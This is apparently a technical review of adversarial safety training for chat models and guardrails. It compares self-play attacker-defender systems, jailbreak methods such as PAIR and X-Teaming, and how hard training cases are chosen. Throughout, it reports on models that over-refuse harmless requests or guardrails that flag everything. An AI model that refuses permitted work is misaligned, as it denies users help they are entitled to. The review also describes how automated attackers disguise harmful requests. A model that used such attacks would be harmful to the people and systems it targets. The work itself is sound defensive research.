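Liu and colleagues trained five chat models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, starting from 26,000 prompts. They left half of the prompts unchanged and had the attacker rewrite the other half. On Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate for disguised requests from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic collection, fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. The rate was 50.5% for a version trained on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions had a rate of about 10% on a collection of role-play jailbreaks.

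The headline reduction of up to 95% is less informative. It matches the result for undisguised requests on Llama 3.1, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

WildJailbreak also supplied the starting prompts for training, so attacks tailored to the finished model are a harder test. One such attack, PAIR, uses a language model to revise a prompt repeatedly based on the target's replies. Its success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 21.8% to 10.8% after training. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, succeeded on 38 of 50 requests before training and 33 afterwards.

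The training also made the model worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against GPT-4 on a standard comparison fell from 36.9% to 21.0%, and Liu and colleagues had to mix in fine-tuning on the model's own earlier replies to restore it. The version trained on fixed attacks lost about as much, so self-play was probably not the cause.

Their most useful finding for anyone building an attacker is that self-play made the attacks more varied. When they trained one attacker against a defender whose weights never changed, a single tactic came to account for 86.3% of its attacks. The attacker kept writing about disinformation campaigns even when the starting prompts were about something else. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure that compares their embeddings.

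Reinforcement learning leads the attacker to use successful tactics more often, and against a fixed defender the same tactic keeps succeeding. When the defender learns to stop that tactic, others start to work better. The attacker trained against a fixed defender also drifted away from the intent of the original prompts, much as Apple's generator did.

However, Wen and colleagues argue against judging attackers by how widely their prompts vary, because varied attacks aren't necessarily strong. They prefer to measure how often attackers beat a defender.

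### Refusing everything

Another weakness of the theorem is that it doesn't distinguish a useful defender from a useless one, as La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) show in *The Attacker in the Mirror*. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts for which no reply scores above 0. A defender that refuses everything scores 0, which is the best it can do against this attacker, and the attacker can't push it lower, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. An ideal defender, which refuses malicious prompts and helps with all others, is also at equilibrium against this attacker. It also averages 0, because it receives no harmless prompts.

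The same thing can happen with a guardrail. On a set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, one scoring rule might give the guardrail a point for each harmful prompt it blocks, while a second also subtracts a point for each harmless prompt it blocks.

| Guardrail | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Score for catches only | Score with the charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
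| Flags everything | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Good but imperfect | 45 | 2 | 45 | 43 |

If a guardrail is rewarded only for catching attacks, one that flags everything scores as well as a perfect guardrail and better than a good one that misses some attacks. Training would therefore push the good guardrail towards flagging everything. With a penalty for false alarms, the guardrail that flags everything scores lowest of the three.

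But the penalty for false alarms works only if the training prompts include harmless ones. An attacker that chose its prompts freely and got no reward for causing false alarms would send only harmful prompts, and a guardrail that flags everything would again score as well as one that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A developer can prevent this by reserving a fixed share of the prompts for harmless ones or by rewarding the attacker for causing false alarms.

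Self-RedTeam does both. Half of its starting prompts are harmless, and the attacker scores when the defender refuses a harmless request. If each part of the reward has size 1, a perfect defender averages 2 points per prompt and one that refuses everything averages 1. La Malfa and colleagues' objection therefore applies more to the theorem than to the training Liu and colleagues ran.

But penalizing refusals of harmless prompts also conflicts with the theorem's proof, which needs a defender that can refuse any prompt and still score 0. Liu and colleagues respond by treating the extra requirements as limits on the players' strategies, including a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless prompts. They say the theorem then applies unchanged. However, this rule excludes the defender that refuses everything, which step 3 of the proof relies on. A defender that refuses exactly the harmful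 prompts could take its place, but the guarantee would then assume that a perfect classifier is available.

A real guardrail will face prompts that it can't classify with certainty. Suppose a prompt is harmful with probability p, a catch earns 1 and a false alarm costs c. Flagging earns p − c(1 − p) on average and passing earns 0, so the guardrail does best by flagging only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

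The guardrail should flag any prompt that is more likely harmful than not when c = 1, but only prompts more than 90% likely to be harmful when c = 9. At c = 9, an attacker whose disguised prompts look 80% likely to be harmful would get all of them through, even though the guardrail is following its best strategy. The choice of c sets the trade-off between missed attacks and over-blocking, and no value eliminates both while some prompts remain ambiguous.

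In practice, the released 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model doesn't refuse everything. Liu and colleagues report that training raised the share of prompts it answered on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from 94.8% to 96.0%. Two rival teams measured small falls instead, from 91.2% to 88.8% (La Malfa and colleagues) and from 94.0% to 90.4% (Wen and colleagues).

Joint training can still make the defender refuse too often. A Llama version without the private reasoning or the added fine-tuning answered only 52.8% of benign look-alikes, which are harmless requests written in the style of an attack, down from 98.4% before training.

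### Does a shared model make a weak attacker?

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, criticize using one model as both attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is bound to be unsafe as a defender. They also worry that training the defender makes the attacker too safe to be useful.

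Some evidence supports the second worry. Paulus et al. and Wen et al. both found that the ordinary, safety-trained Llama 3.1 tends to refuse to write attacks. Paulus et al. switched to a version without its safety guardrails, while Wen et al. first fine-tuned their attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies. In self-play, the attacker and defender share weights, so each update that strengthens the defender's refusals also changes the attacker.

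La Malfa and colleagues put this in mathematical terms. If π is the shared model, the combined update for both roles follows

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \nabla \log \pi(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term changes how the model replies, and the second changes which attacks it writes. When the defender resists an attack, r is positive, so the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. When an attack succeeds, r is negative, so the update makes the unsafe reply less likely and the attack more likely. Both changes act on the same weights, so they can interfere. La Malfa and colleagues argue that training settles into a compromise that is bad for both roles.

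This shows that interference is possible, but not how large it is. A separate attacker would also drop attacks that fail, and in a zero-sum game a better defender lowers the attacker's score whether or not they share weights. The formula also leaves out the instructions that assign the model its role, and a model can behave quite differently under different instructions. Liu and colleagues normalize the rewards for each role separately, which they found critical for learning both.

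To test the effect, La Malfa and colleagues built Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the original model and trains two small sets of additional weights, one for the attacker and one for the defender. The largest set-up for the 14-billion-parameter model adds about 250 million parameters.

The clearest comparison tests both kinds of attacker against the same untrained Qwen model on 100 harmful requests. At 3 billion parameters, the separate attacker succeeded on 35% and Self-RedTeam's on 18%. At 7 billion, the figures were 24% and 9%. Since the target was the same, the higher rates mean the separate attackers were stronger in this test. Sharing a model with the defender may not be the whole reason for Self-RedTeam's lower rates, because Self-RedTeam changes all of the model's weights while the method with separate attackers changes few. The separate attackers also wrote much longer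 prompts, averaging 251 tokens against 90 at the 7-billion size.

La Malfa and colleagues then ran a small cross-play test, pitting each method's attacker against the other's defender. The separate attackers beat Self-RedTeam's defenders 17% of the time at the smaller size and 18% at the larger. Self-RedTeam's attackers beat the separate defenders 6% of the time at both sizes. They conclude that the shared defender is more permissive, but the gap could come entirely from the separate attackers being stronger. Running both attackers against both defenders would have distinguished the two explanations.

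Stronger attackers didn't reliably produce better defenders either. At 3 billion parameters, the separate version did better on all seven measures of refusing harmful requests. At 7 billion, each method did better on three and they tied on the seventh. At 14 billion, Self-RedTeam did better on five.

### How separate models compare

Wen and colleagues' system, MAGIC, trains two full models in turns. The attacker stays fixed for a number of steps while the defender learns, and then the defender stays fixed while the attacker learns. Paulus and colleagues' system, AdvGame, updates two separate models at the same time.

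AdvGame also drops zero-sum scoring, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Paulus and colleagues argue that this scoring would let the attacker win by confusing the defender into writing nonsense, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Their attacker scores on a harmful prompt only to the extent that the defender complies, and on a harmless prompt only to the extent that the defender avoids answering.

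The severity of the nonsense problem depends on the judge. Under Self-RedTeam's labels, a nonsense reply to a harmless prompt would probably count as a harmless non-refusal and earn the defender full marks. This separate flaw may be one reason Liu and colleagues needed the extra conversational training.

All three teams tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with PAIR. The table gives attack success rates. The teams used different settings, so only figures within a row are comparable.

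| Results published with | Before training | Self-RedTeam | Separate attacker and defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-RedTeam | 30.5% | 18.5% | not tested |
| MAGIC | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |

Separate models do better in both comparisons, but each comparison comes from the team that built the winning system. AdvGame's 7.2% is also due in large part to its training method, in which the judge picks the better of two replies instead of scoring each one. A version that scored each reply, the closest match to Self-RedTeam, reached 15.0%. Even that version differs from Self-RedTeam in its rewards as well as its separate weights. AdvGame also used a judge with 32 billion parameters and ran for up to 48 hours on 16 processors, while Self-RedTeam's runs took two to four hours on four processors.

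Self-RedTeam did slightly better than AdvGame (23.4% versus 25.3%) against GCG, an attack that searches for unreadable strings of characters. AdvGame's developers don't try to defend against that kind of attack.

MAGIC's most impressive results need a different caution, because the guardrail model that scored them, Qwen3Guard, had also supplied MAGIC's rewards during training. Self-RedTeam had trained with a different judge. On disguised requests from the WildGuard test set, the attack success rate was 2.3% for MAGIC and 25.5% for Self-RedTeam. When GPT-4o judged replies to several adaptive attacks on HarmBench, MAGIC still beat Self-RedTeam in every comparison, but by a smaller margin of about 4 to 12 percentage points.

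Wen and colleagues also removed parts of MAGIC to see what the adapting attacker contributes. The table shows how often disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak succeeded and how many harmless prompts the model answered.

| Version | Attack success rate | Benign look-alikes answered | XSTest prompts answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker, plain harmful prompts | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
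| Attacker with fixed weights | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full system lets through more attacks than either reduced version, but it answers more of the look-alikes, and more XSTest prompts than the version with a fixed attacker. That may well be a better balance, but Wen and colleagues didn't compare the versions at the same rate of over-blocking. That comparison is harder to arrange for a chat model than for a guardrail with an adjustable threshold.

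A cross-play table of MAGIC's saved attackers and defenders, run on 320 HarmBench requests, shows that the attackers improved early in training and then progressed with more difficulty. Wen and colleagues interpret this as the game settling into an equilibrium, but an attacker that had stopped finding new strategies would produce the same pattern. X-Teaming, which was not used in training, still succeeded on 85.4% of requests when given ten attempts at each, compared with 94.9% before training and 89.9% with Self-RedTeam.

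### What the defenders of self-play can reply

One good argument for self-play is that it uses considerably fewer resources than training a second full model. Liu and colleagues found that it needed no more memory than training on fixed attacks, though it took 44 to 48% longer. However, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play shows that the attacker and defender can be kept separate without the resources a second full model requires.

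The other argument is that no one has measured as much damage as the criticism implies. Self-RedTeam beats training on fixed attacks, and in its critics' own tests it wins on five of seven measures at 14 billion parameters. Neither result should happen if the two roles cancelled each other out. There is decent evidence that the shared attacker is weak, but the evidence that this leaves the defender weak is mixed and comes mostly from smaller models.

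Liu and colleagues also checked whether the defender had merely learned to exploit WildGuard, the judge used in training. When they trained with Qwen3Guard instead and tested with WildGuard, most of the safety scores improved further. Attack success also fell in their PAIR and X-Teaming tests, which used judges that had played no part in training. These results make it unlikely that the whole gain comes from exploiting one judge, but they don't rule out blind spots that the judges share.

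Models trained this way can learn to exploit the judge. When Paulus and colleagues replaced their paired comparisons with single scores, the scores improved during training, but results on separate tests of safety and usefulness got worse.

### Which problems carry over to a guardrail

A guardrail team can easily avoid the shared-weights problem because the classifier and the attacker do different jobs and are normally separate models, as in DARWIN. A guardrail that only outputs a label can't give anyone harmful instructions, so there is also less reason to worry that a model able to write attacks is itself unsafe. Nor can an attacker win by making the guardrail write nonsense.

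Flagging everything is probably a greater danger for a guardrail than refusing everything is for a chat model, because a small shift in the guardrail's scores can move many harmless prompts over the threshold at once. Including harmless prompts in training, as DARWIN does, guards against this.

Attacks also lose diversity when the target is a guardrail, because the loss comes from how the attacker is rewarded and not from the kind of model it attacks. A guardrail that trains on thousands of versions of one disguise may learn little about other disguises.

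Training a guardrail instead of a chat model changes the judge's role. A guardrail that screens prompts can take its labels from the original prompts, as DARWIN's does, so only the intent check needs a judge. A guardrail that screens replies needs a label for every reply, so the team again has to find a reliable judge. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC could use an existing guardrail as the judge because they were training a chat model. A team that labeled its training data with its current guardrail would train the next version to repeat the current one's mistakes.

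## How is a case's failure rate measured and used?

A team that already has plenty of attacks still has to choose which ones to train on. The usual guide is a case's failure rate, the share of repeated samples on which the current model gets that case wrong. To estimate it, the team runs the model K times on the same case, with some randomness in how the model picks each word, and counts the errors:

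$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{errors}}{K}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

Here p is the true failure rate, the one you would measure with a very large number of samples, and the standard error is the typical gap between the estimate and p. A guardrail makes an error when its label doesn't match the recorded one. For a chat model, a judge has to decide whether each reply is an error, so the judge's mistakes add noise to the estimate.

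Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, drew 64 replies from a chat model for each of 5,000 harmful prompts. If a prompt's true failure rate is 10%, the rate measured from 64 replies has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so about two thirds of measurements fall between 6% and 14%. That is fairly precise, but it required 320,000 replies in total.

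Many teams use far fewer samples. *DT-Guard* (2026) samples the model three times on each case and treats the case as mastered if all three answers are right. A case that the model gets wrong 20% of the time would still pass this check 51% of the time (0.8³).

Small samples can also make easy cases look hard. If a model gets a case wrong only 5% of the time, eight samples will include at least one error 34% of the time. Suppose a pool has 9,000 cases like that and 1,000 that the model gets wrong half the time. Keeping every case with at least one error would select about 3,030 of the easy cases and 996 of the hard ones, so about three quarters of the selected cases would be easy.

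The formula can hide this problem. The true p is unknown, so teams substitute the estimate, which makes the standard error zero for a case with no wrong answers. But at the usual 95% confidence level, three correct answers out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, and 64 out of 64 with a rate as high as 4.6%.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, estimated how much this noise changes a list of hard cases. They tested a model with half a billion parameters on 1,023 maths problems and called a problem hard if the model got it wrong at least 90% of the time. They defined the agreement between lists from two separate measurements of the same model as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The estimated agreement was 0.63 with 8 samples per problem and 0.73 with 16. At 0.63, nearly a quarter of the problems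 on one list are missing from the other. An agreement of 0.80 takes about 40 samples, and 0.90 takes a projected 242. These numbers depend on how many cases lie near the cut-off, so they would be different for a pool of jailbreaks.

Splitting the samples into blocks lowers agreement between the lists. Agreement was 0.88 when Chakma and colleagues used 128 samples to make one estimate, and 0.79 when they split the same samples into four blocks and kept only the problems that every block marked as hard.

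A noisy list doesn't always harm training, however. One experiment compared models trained with two selection rules, which removed 5% and 27.6% of the usable training signal. The models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, but the experiment was too small to detect differences of that size reliably.

If a guardrail outputs only a label, a single run is enough to measure its failure rate on a case, without sampling noise. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, answers "yes" or "no", and the probability it gives the wrong answer is the failure rate that repeated sampling would approach. A guardrail that writes out its reasoning first still needs repeated samples, because its verdict depends on that reasoning, which varies between runs.

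### Why the scores go stale

A failure rate describes one version of the model, and every training update changes it. A case that was hard at the start may be easy after a few hundred updates, and the model may again start to fail on cases it once handled well.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, followed this in a chat model learning to call software tools. They tracked the difficulty of a fixed set of cases through 14 passes over the data. Most cases became easier, and a fixed difficulty band that had covered the useful cases at the start missed most of them after a few passes. Their remedy is to centre the band on the current average difficulty and update each case's score with a moving average:

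$$\hat{R}_{\text{new}} = \eta\, \hat{R}_{\text{old}} + (1-\eta)\, \tilde{R}$$

R̃ is the average reward from the case's latest samples, scaled to between 0 and 1. The difficulty is 1 minus the moving average. If η is 0.5, an old score of 0.2 and a new result of 0.8 combine to give 0.5. A larger η smooths out more noise but makes the score slower to reflect real change. The method updates a case's score only when it selects that case for training, so the scores of unselected cases still become outdated.

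When Liu and colleagues set the starting scores from 128 samples per case, the trained model got 72.2% on a tool-use test. With random starting scores, it got 65.8%, slightly below the 66.7% it got with no selection. So bad starting scores can cancel the benefit of selection, even when later updates gradually correct them.

The best evidence for remeasuring failure rates during training comes from Bae, Hong and colleagues' *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. When they chose the problems once, using the starting model's scores, the trained model averaged 26.3% over five tests, the same as with no filtering. It averaged 29.8% when they rechecked the problems at every training step.

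Rechecking a case's failure rate takes little extra work in group-based reinforcement learning, because the algorithm already samples several answers to each prompt. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't produce those samples, so a team that trains its guardrail that way has to pause training to measure again. Some of the apparent change between measurements will be noise. In the maths experiment by Chakma and colleagues, resampling one unchanged model at 32 samples per problem produced about 81% as much disagreement as comparing separately trained models.

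### Four uses of a failure rate

A team can use the scores to select, order, weight or replay cases. Papers often describe any of these methods as training on hard cases, but these methods change different things, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for another.

Selection changes which cases the model trains on. A well-known early version is online hard-example mining, which Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick introduced in 2016 for finding objects in photographs. Their program computed the loss on every candidate region of an image and trained only on the regions with the highest loss. Most regions were empty background that the detector already handled, so skipping them saved effort.

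Ordering keeps the same cases but changes their sequence. Bengio and colleagues named this idea curriculum learning in 2009. They started with easy examples and added harder ones later, whereas some safety researchers now start with the hardest. Ordering becomes selection if training stops early. Gupta and colleagues, for example, sort their prompts from hardest to easiest and report results at the halfway point, when the model has trained only on the harder half.

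Weighting keeps every case but makes some count more in the loss. Freund and Schapire's AdaBoost, from the 1990s, trains a series of simple classifiers and gives more weight each time to the examples that the last one got wrong. Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues at Facebook introduced in 2017, does something similar within a single model. If q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the loss is

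$$L = -(1-q)^{\gamma} \log q$$

With γ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and a case with q = 0.1 has about 22 times the loss of a case with q = 0.9. With γ = 2, the ratio is about 1,770, so the easy cases contribute almost nothing to training.

Replaying means training again on earlier cases. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind proposed prioritised experience replay for programs learning to play Atari games. The program stored its past moves and trained most often on those whose outcomes it had predicted worst. Because this distorts the mix of training data, the method gave frequently replayed moves a smaller weight.

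These methods overlap. Selecting cases is the same as giving the others a weight of zero, and in supervised training, training on a case twice is close to doubling its weight. In reinforcement learning, the updated model writes new answers each time a case is replayed, so a replay also provides a new measurement of the case's failure rate. An experiment that changes both the selection and the order of cases can't show which change helped.

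### Why the hardest cases may teach little

It seems natural to train most on the cases that the model gets wrong most often. With GRPO this can fail, because only a group that mixes right and wrong answers teaches the model anything about correctness. If the failure rate is p and the group has G answers, the chance of getting a mixture is

$$1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G}$$

The table shows this chance for a group of eight.

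| Failure rate | Chance of a mixed group |
| --- | --- |
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% |
| 5% or 95% | 33.7% |
| 20% or 80% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 99.2% |

*DRIFT* (2026) uses this calculation to reserve full-strength GRPO updates for problems with failure rates between 20% and 80%. Larger groups help with harder cases because they are more likely to include a correct answer. At a failure rate of 90%, all the answers in a group of eight are wrong 43% of the time. With 16 answers, the figure is 18.5%, as *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates.

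*SCOPE* (2026) points out that, with GRPO's scaling, the squared advantages add up to the same total in every mixed group, so very hard cases lose signal because their groups are rarely mixed. For a group of eight answers, that total is eight. If one answer is right, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. If four are right, they get +1 each and the wrong ones get −1 each. Without the scaling, the average signal would follow p(1 − p), which peaks more sharply at one half.

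Bae and colleagues offer a more general argument. They compare the starting model with the best model that training could reach, given a penalty of strength β for moving away from the start. They claim that the distance between the two models on a given prompt is at least

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

and conclude that cases with p near one half have the most to teach. But this is only an approximation for large β. With β = 1 and a failure rate of 10%, the true distance is 0.035, which is less than the supposed minimum of 0.045. At β = 0.001, the setting in *MATCH*, the distance is greatest for cases that the model gets wrong about 99.9% of the time. The hardest solvable cases then have the most room for improvement, but the model almost never produces a right answer to learn from. The calculation about mixed groups is the better argument for middling cases.

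The experiments by Bae and colleagues support their conclusion anyway. This table gives average scores on five maths tests for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Problems kept at each step | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| All | 26.3% |
| All except those with every answer wrong | 24.9% |
| All except those with every answer right | 24.2% |
| Only those with mixed answers | 27.3% |
| Only those solved 30–70% of the time | 30.1% |

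The second and third rows are odd. Problems with uniform answers contribute almost nothing, so replacing some of them with others shouldn't lower the score. Removing both kinds also raised it. Differences of one or two points in this table may be noise. The gain from keeping only problems of middling difficulty is larger, and a 7-billion-parameter model also improved, from 39.6% to 41.8%.

A shortage of mixed groups doesn't fully explain why models learn slowly from hard cases. Chakma and colleagues studied problems that earlier researchers had labelled unlearnable because the model sometimes solved them but barely improved. The model did improve on these problems, at about a third of the rate for other hard problems. More than a fifth of those they checked had produced at least as many useful updates as the faster-learning hard problems did on average, yet the model still improved slowly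 on them, for unknown reasons.

How far this applies to a guardrail depends on its training method. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a guardrail that reasons before giving its verdict and trains with GRPO on hard samples, so it gains little from cases it always gets wrong. In supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy loss, by contrast, the gradient on the model's raw score for the correct label is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives that label. A case with q = 0.1 therefore produces a gradient nine times as large as one with q = 0.9. The hardest cases have the most influence, which is a problem if their labels are wrong.

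### Label errors collect among the hard cases

A model can appear to fail a case because it is wrong or because the recorded label is wrong. Suppose a guardrail's training pool has 10,000 cases, 2% of them mislabelled, and the model gives the true label 90% of the time. It gets 980 of the 9,800 correctly labelled cases wrong. It also gives the true label on 180 of the 200 mislabelled cases, which count as failures because the recorded label is different. So 180 of the 1,160 apparent failures, or 15.5%, are label errors, compared with 2% of cases in the full pool.

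The problem grows as the model improves.

| Model's accuracy on the true label | Real failures | Label errors that look like failures | Label errors as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 980 | 180 | 15.5% |
| 95% | 490 | 190 | 27.9% |
| 99% | 98 | 198 | 66.9% |

Repeated sampling can raise the share of label errors further. Suppose a 90%-accurate model judges each case three times and the team keeps only the cases it fails every time. If the model always repeats its verdict, label errors still make up 15.5% of the kept cases. If each sample instead has an independent 90% chance of giving the true label, about 146 mislabelled cases and about 10 correctly labelled ones fail all three times, so label errors make up 94%. The share for real models is somewhere in between, because they tend to repeat their mistakes on the same cases.

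The calculation assumes that mislabelled cases are as easy for the model as the rest. They may well be harder, since both people and models make mistakes on ambiguous prompts. If the model gave the true label on only 60% of them, mislabelled cases would make up about 11% of apparent failures.

The damage from a mislabelled case depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model hardest towards the false label when the model is most confident of the true one. Under GRPO, the case has no effect if every answer in the group gives the true label, because all the answers then score zero. But if one of eight answers matches the false label, that answer gets a large advantage of +2.65, and the update makes the mistake more likely.

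As a remedy, the Apple team dropped the 20% of cases with the highest loss, which also throws away real hard cases. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) look for cases where the model's answers disagree, partly to separate difficult cases from labelling errors. Having people check the labels of the hardest cases would keep more useful data but take more work.

### Safety Self-Play, a worked example

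Safety Self-Play, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, published in January 2026, uses past failures as a replay pool. Like Self-RedTeam, it trains one chat model as both attacker and defender. A training step works like this:

1. The model takes one of 5,000 harmful goals and, as attacker, writes a disguised prompt. Then, as defender, it replies.
2. An outside judge scores the reply from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The defender's reward is (5 − score)/4, and the attacker's is 1 minus that.
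3. If the defender's reward is below 0.5, the prompt goes into a defence pool. If the attacker's reward is below 0.5, the goal goes into an attack pool.
4. Once each pool holds more than eight items, the program picks some to replay and scores them again with the current model.
5. An item leaves the pool if its new reward is at least 0.5. Otherwise the new reward replaces the old one.
6. The model trains on the new and replayed attempts together.

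To choose what to replay, the program gives each item i a priority:

$$\text{priority}_i = (1 - \bar{r}_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

Here r̄ is the item's latest reward, n is the number of times the program has replayed it, and c is √2. N is the number of items in the pool, although the algorithm listing defines it as the total number of replays. This is an upper-confidence rule, a standard way to divide attempts between options that look good and options with few trials. The first term favours bad failures, and the second favours items with few replays.

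Each pool levels off at about 80 items. Because the judge gives whole-number scores, an item in the pool can only have a reward of 0 or 0.25. With N = 80, the priorities are:

| Replays so far | Reward 0 | Reward 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.96 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.09 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 2.23 |

An item with no replays always comes before a replayed one, however bad the replayed item's failure. The reward outweighs a difference of one replay only at the bottom of the table, where an item with three replays and a reward of 0 ranks just ahead of one with two replays and a reward of 0.25. So the rule mostly cycles through the items, taking the worse failures first in each round.

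The pool also relies on very noisy measurements. Each replay is a single sample (K = 1), and one safe reply removes the item. A prompt that the defender still fails on half the time therefore has an even chance of leaving at its next replay. Borderline failures never enter the defence pool, because a judge's score of 3 gives a reward of exactly 0.5, yet Wang and colleagues count a score of 3 as a successful attack when they test the model.

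To find out what replay adds, they trained some versions without it and others on items picked at random from the pool. This table gives each model's attack success rate, averaged over six attack methods.

| Model | Before training | Self-play, no replay | Random replay | Upper-confidence replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
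| Vicuna-7B | 81.3% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Mistral 3 8B | 74.9% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Self-play accounts for most of the reduction. Random replay then removes about one percentage point, and the upper-confidence rule removes between 0.3 and 2.2 more. Wang and colleagues report that the full system did best against every attack, but random replay did better in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and attack, three of them on Mistral. The Vicuna average is also uncertain, because the success rate for one attack is 10.1% in this comparison and 5.1% in the main results. Testing a version of the rule that counts only past replays would show whether including the size of the failure makes a difference.

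Using separate models for the attacker and defender raised the average attack success rate on Qwen to 6.2%. This is evidence against the claim by critics of self-play that sharing one model weakens both roles.

None of these comparisons measures over-blocking. All the training goals are harmful, so the reward does not discourage the defender from refusing everything. The finished Qwen model refused 25.3% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a test of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Four other defences refused more, but without a figure for the untrained model, we cannot tell how much of the 25.3% comes from training. If replaying failures also made the model refuse more harmless requests, part of its advantage in the table would come from over-blocking.

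## Does training on the hardest cases first beat a random order?

Gupta and colleagues tried this on two protected models, Meta's chat models Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which already had safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each on jailbreak prompts sorted from hardest to easiest, and another on the same prompts in random order. When the training also included harmless prompts, the hardest-first copies let fewer attacks through but refused more harmless requests. However, they tested the copies halfway through training, when the two copies of each model had trained on different prompts, so the result can't show whether order matters.

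Suppose a pool has four cases, A to D, from hardest to easiest. One model trains on them in the order A, B, C, D, and another in the order C, A, D, B. After two cases, the first has trained on A and B and the second on C and A, so a difference between the models could come from selection or from order. After four cases, both have trained on everything once, so only the order differs. To test selection alone, you would pick two halves of the pool, shuffle each one, and give a separate model a full training run on each half.

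### Five training sets from one pool

The researchers prepared the data separately for each model:

1. They took 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and drew 64 replies to each one from the model they were about to train.
2. Three guardrail models (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama-Guard-3) labelled every reply. A reply counted as a failure if at least two of them labelled it harmful.
3. They kept the prompts that had drawn at least one harmful and at least one harmless reply. This left an eligible pool of 2,388 prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model.
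4. For each eligible prompt, they picked one of the harmless replies at random as the reply the model should learn to give. Every training set used the same reply for the same prompt.

Most of the discarded prompts had never drawn a harmful reply. Only 5 prompts on the 8B model and 8 on the 3B model always drew harmful replies, and the researchers dropped those because there was no harmless reply for the model to copy. A guardrail learns a label instead of a reply, so a team could still train it on cases it always gets wrong.

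The eligible pool is mostly easy. On the 8B model, 31% of the prompts have a failure rate below 5%, and only 10% have a failure rate of 60% or more. The published distribution implies an average failure rate of roughly 38% for the harder half and 4% for the easier half, so a random half would average about 21%.

Two of the sets also include benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. These come from WildJailbreak, which includes them to counter over-blocking (Jiang, 2024, *WildTeaming at Scale*). Gupta and colleagues sampled 3,000 of these prompts, drew four replies to each from the model, and kept the prompts it had answered at least once. For each prompt they kept, they used one of those answers as the training target.

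| Training set | Prompts | Order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | The eligible pool | Hardest to easiest |
| Random | The eligible pool | Shuffled |
| Control | The same number of ordinary harmless prompts | Shuffled |
| Hard-Mixed | The eligible pool and as many look-alikes | Alternating, with harmful prompts from hardest to easiest |
| Random-Mixed | The eligible pool and as many look-alikes | Alternating, with harmful prompts shuffled |

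Both mixed sets contain the same look-alikes at the same positions. Training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Each model went through its set once, with ten prompts per update.

All the published results come from the halfway checkpoint, saved after half the training set. By then, the 8B model trained on Hard has had about 120 updates on the 1,194 hardest prompts, and the one trained on Random has had the same number on 1,194 randomly chosen prompts. The mixed versions have had about 240 updates, because they have trained on the same harmful prompts plus an equal number of look-alikes.

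### Fewer attacks, more refusals

The first two columns of figures show attack success rates on disguised harmful prompts, and the others show the share of harmless prompts the model refused. WildGuardMix is a second collection of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks | WildGuardMix attacks | WildJailbreak look-alikes refused | WildGuardMix look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
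| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, before training | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| 8B, Control | 12.8% | 4.7% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| 8B, Hard | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| 8B, Random | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| 8B, Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| 8B, Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |
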